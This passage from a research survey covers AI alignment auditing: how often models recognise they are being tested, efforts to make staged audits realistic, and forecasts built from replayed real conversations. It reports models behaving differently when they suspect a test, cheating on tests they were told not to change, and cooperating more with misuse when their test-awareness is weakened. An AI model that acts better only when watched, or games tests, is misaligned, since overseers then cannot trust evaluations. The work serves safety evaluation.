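Because Petri can go back and try again, testers also have to choose how to score an audit with several branches. If the target misbehaves only in the first of four branches, the result is 100% if the tester counts misbehaviour in any branch, 25% if the tester averages over branches, and 0% if only the last branch counts. Souly and colleagues therefore report all three measures.

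A failure in a staged conversation is still a real failure, because customers will use the same model. If the model leaks a client's records in a believable conversation, its developer has a fault to fix. The failure is weaker evidence of a fault if the situation is very unlikely to arise, or if the model's reasoning shows that it treated the conversation as fiction.

Converting the rate into a real-world frequency would require an importance weight p(x)/q(x) for each conversation, which is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the simulation. With an open-weight auditor, a tester could calculate the probability of everything the auditor wrote, but nobody can say how likely a real user, inbox and file system would have been to produce the same words.

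### How often models recognise a test

Driving software can't distinguish a perfect simulation from a real road. A language model has an additional source of clues that it is being tested, because its training text includes discussions of AI safety tests. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and the simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model's outputs mention that it might be in a test.

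In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1% respectively. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an older set of scenarios, which staged opportunities for blackmail and worse, because the model often identified them as tests. The company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies (quoted in Willison, 2025).

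Training can increase these mentions. In one large reinforcement learning run, their rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about joint research with OpenAI.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations. At each model's best layer, a probe had a more than 70% chance of ranking a random test prompt as more test-like than a random deployment prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe might only be detecting the format of test questions, so this result alone doesn't establish that the distinction affects the model's answers.

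Anthropic likewise found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely separate tests from real use, but reported only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company looked for the effect directly. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined each audit, and a judge decided whether recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no indication of the direction or size of the effect on those choices. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might act recklessly because it treats the consequences as imaginary.

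### Making the scenarios more realistic

Souly and colleagues distinguish two sources of clues that a model is being tested. Some clues come from the environment, such as a tool that returns obviously fake data, and better simulation can remove them. Others come from the task. For example, a sudden opportunity for an assistant to prevent its own shutdown suggests a test, however well the auditor writes the simulated emails.

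Petri 2.0 made the simulated environment more plausible by adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting before the target receives them. Anthropic's researchers also rewrote the seed instructions, for example by supplying names and places so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced mentions of testing by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone reduced them by 37.2%, and the new seeds alone by 21.7%.

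Mentions stop being informative once they become rare, so later studies use the realism win rate. A model sees a staged transcript beside a real one and has to pick the real one. The win rate is how often it picks the staged one instead, so 50% means it can't tell them apart. Like the measures of realism for generated traffic, the win rate depends on the real examples used for comparison, and these studies had only a few dozen.

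In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to copy from. The win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in coding tasks but stayed near zero in a scenario about shutdown. Rewriting that scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%, so the task itself still made most of the tests recognizable as tests.

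Souly and colleagues found the same division. They copied the tools and prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and staged ordinary tasks taken from their own colleagues' work. The best model identified the staged version in only 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But every model they tested could pick out the sabotage scenarios.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computing time on each of the auditor's messages. The auditor drafts four versions of each, and a second copy of the target criticises anything that looks staged. The auditor revises each draft twice, and the copy then chooses the version that looks most like real use.

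| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, revised messages | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Using Dish to run coding audits inside a real coding assistant raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the rate reached only 2% or 3% for the four other models. Even after these improvements, most of the newer models could almost always identify the staged transcript.

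The revisions also tended to pull the audits away from what the tester had asked for. This happened most with GPT-5.5, whose criticism mentioned the goal of the seed instruction in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Realism still improved when the researchers counted only the seeds where the audit stayed on topic. A tester who mainly wants to find failures may do better to use the extra computing time for longer, branching audits. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, with several branches, the worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the revised audits but was less realistic.

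### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Making a scenario more realistic usually changes the scenario too, so a change in behaviour is hard to interpret. Ahlqvist and colleagues' revised audits were subtler, more gradual and longer. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they were embedded in routine work. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the standard audits had come largely from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, and the revised audits no longer created the conditions that prompted such steps. Both results may have little to do with whether the models recognised that they were being tested. After Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that had become less obvious.

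Kissane and colleagues gave the target model coding tasks with a test that no honest solution could pass, and told it not to change the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the realistic versions as in the others. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more, but the margins of error were wide.

Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the scenario fixed. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of one in which researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more cautious when it recognises a test, in which case audits underestimate misuse in the real world. Alternatively, the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real users.

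A simple experiment from November 2026 found a much larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment tested one line in one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The line might also act as a hint to behave well, but it barely affected the older model.

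If such an effect is common, a moderate gain in realism may not help much. For example, a model might cheat 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of its tests, the measured rate is 7.3%, nearly five times lower than the 34% rate. If it recognised only half of them, the measured rate would still be only 20.5%.

OpenAI has stated that models' recognition of tests has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. The size and even the direction of the effect seem to differ between models, so it isn't safe to apply a correction measured on one release to the next.

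### Tests built from real conversations

A test that starts from a real conversation contains few artificial clues that it is a test. To measure this, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations with replays of them and with conventional tests. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as real or a test. Other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how people oversee it.

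| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding problems | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Most of the conventional tests were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations that the model misclassified as tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

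Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the correlation between the rates that replays predicted and the real rates after release was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, which a developer would already know from the previous model. The correlation could therefore be high even though the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change.

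The timing of those forecasts also affects how strong they are as evidence. Williams and colleagues registered them on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The April forecasts therefore could not have been fitted to those rates, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts. The March forecasts beat the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories. The April forecasts beat it in 12, or 11 after the researchers corrected errors in the data.

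Replays can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. An automated search of simulated conversations would have found GPT-5.1's calculator hacking before release, but this is the only example so far, and it comes from a retrospective analysis.

Conversations in which a model uses tools are harder to replay, because the new model may open a file that the old one never opened. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They gave this simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model compared pairs of real and simulated sessions, it mistook the simulated one for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, up from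 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. In simulated sessions with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found rates of misaligned behaviour close to those in real sessions, roughly within the margins of error.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay risky conversations more often than they occur and then correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does. This would help with rare events in existing traffic, but not with situations that no user has yet been in.

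### Simulated users in a mental-health crisis

People in a mental-health crisis send a small share of the messages a chatbot receives, but a bad answer can seriously harm them. Developers can't ethically expose them to an untested model, so simulated users are an attractive alternative. One of Petri Bloom's built-in tests checks whether a model validates a user's fantastical beliefs instead of grounding the conversation.

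Clinicians are well placed to judge whether such a user is believable. A psychiatrist might notice that the simulated person lists symptoms in textbook order, or gives up a fixed belief after one gentle question, which other raters may miss. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) used Bloom's first two stages to generate scenarios on many subjects. On average, 100 participants recruited for their knowledge of AI rated the scenarios 4.10 out of 5 for realism and 3.86 for plausibility. People like these can recognise a natural exchange with a chatbot, but most have probably never spoken to someone in a psychotic episode.

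Using a language model to judge realism could make simulated users less realistic. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with one another, it rated those with users in vulnerable or unusual situations as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. An auditor that revised its messages to satisfy this judge could remove the features that distinguish a person in crisis from other users. Clinicians could instead try to identify the simulated conversations in a mixture with real ones that people had agreed to share. Cooke and colleagues used a similar mixture to test their edited X-rays.

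Even if clinicians can't tell simulated conversations from real ones, the simulated set may contain the wrong proportions of different kinds of conversation. Clinicians mostly see people who have sought or received care, and these people may write differently from those who confide only in a chatbot. Suppose researchers find that one in 5,000 privacy-protected conversations involves a user with delusions, and that a model encourages the delusion in 10% of simulated cases. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one harmful conversation in 50,000, which is reliable only if the simulated users match the real ones in severity, subject and persistence.

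The 10% figure may be too high, because Bloom's agent tries to produce the failure and a person in crisis usually does not. It may also be too low, because a simulated conversation ends after a set number of turns, while a real user can return to the same belief every night for months.

A developer can compare two models without knowing how many users are in crisis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports mental-health results comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. Such a comparison can reveal a decline between releases, provided that the test conversations include the kinds in which the new model has become worse.
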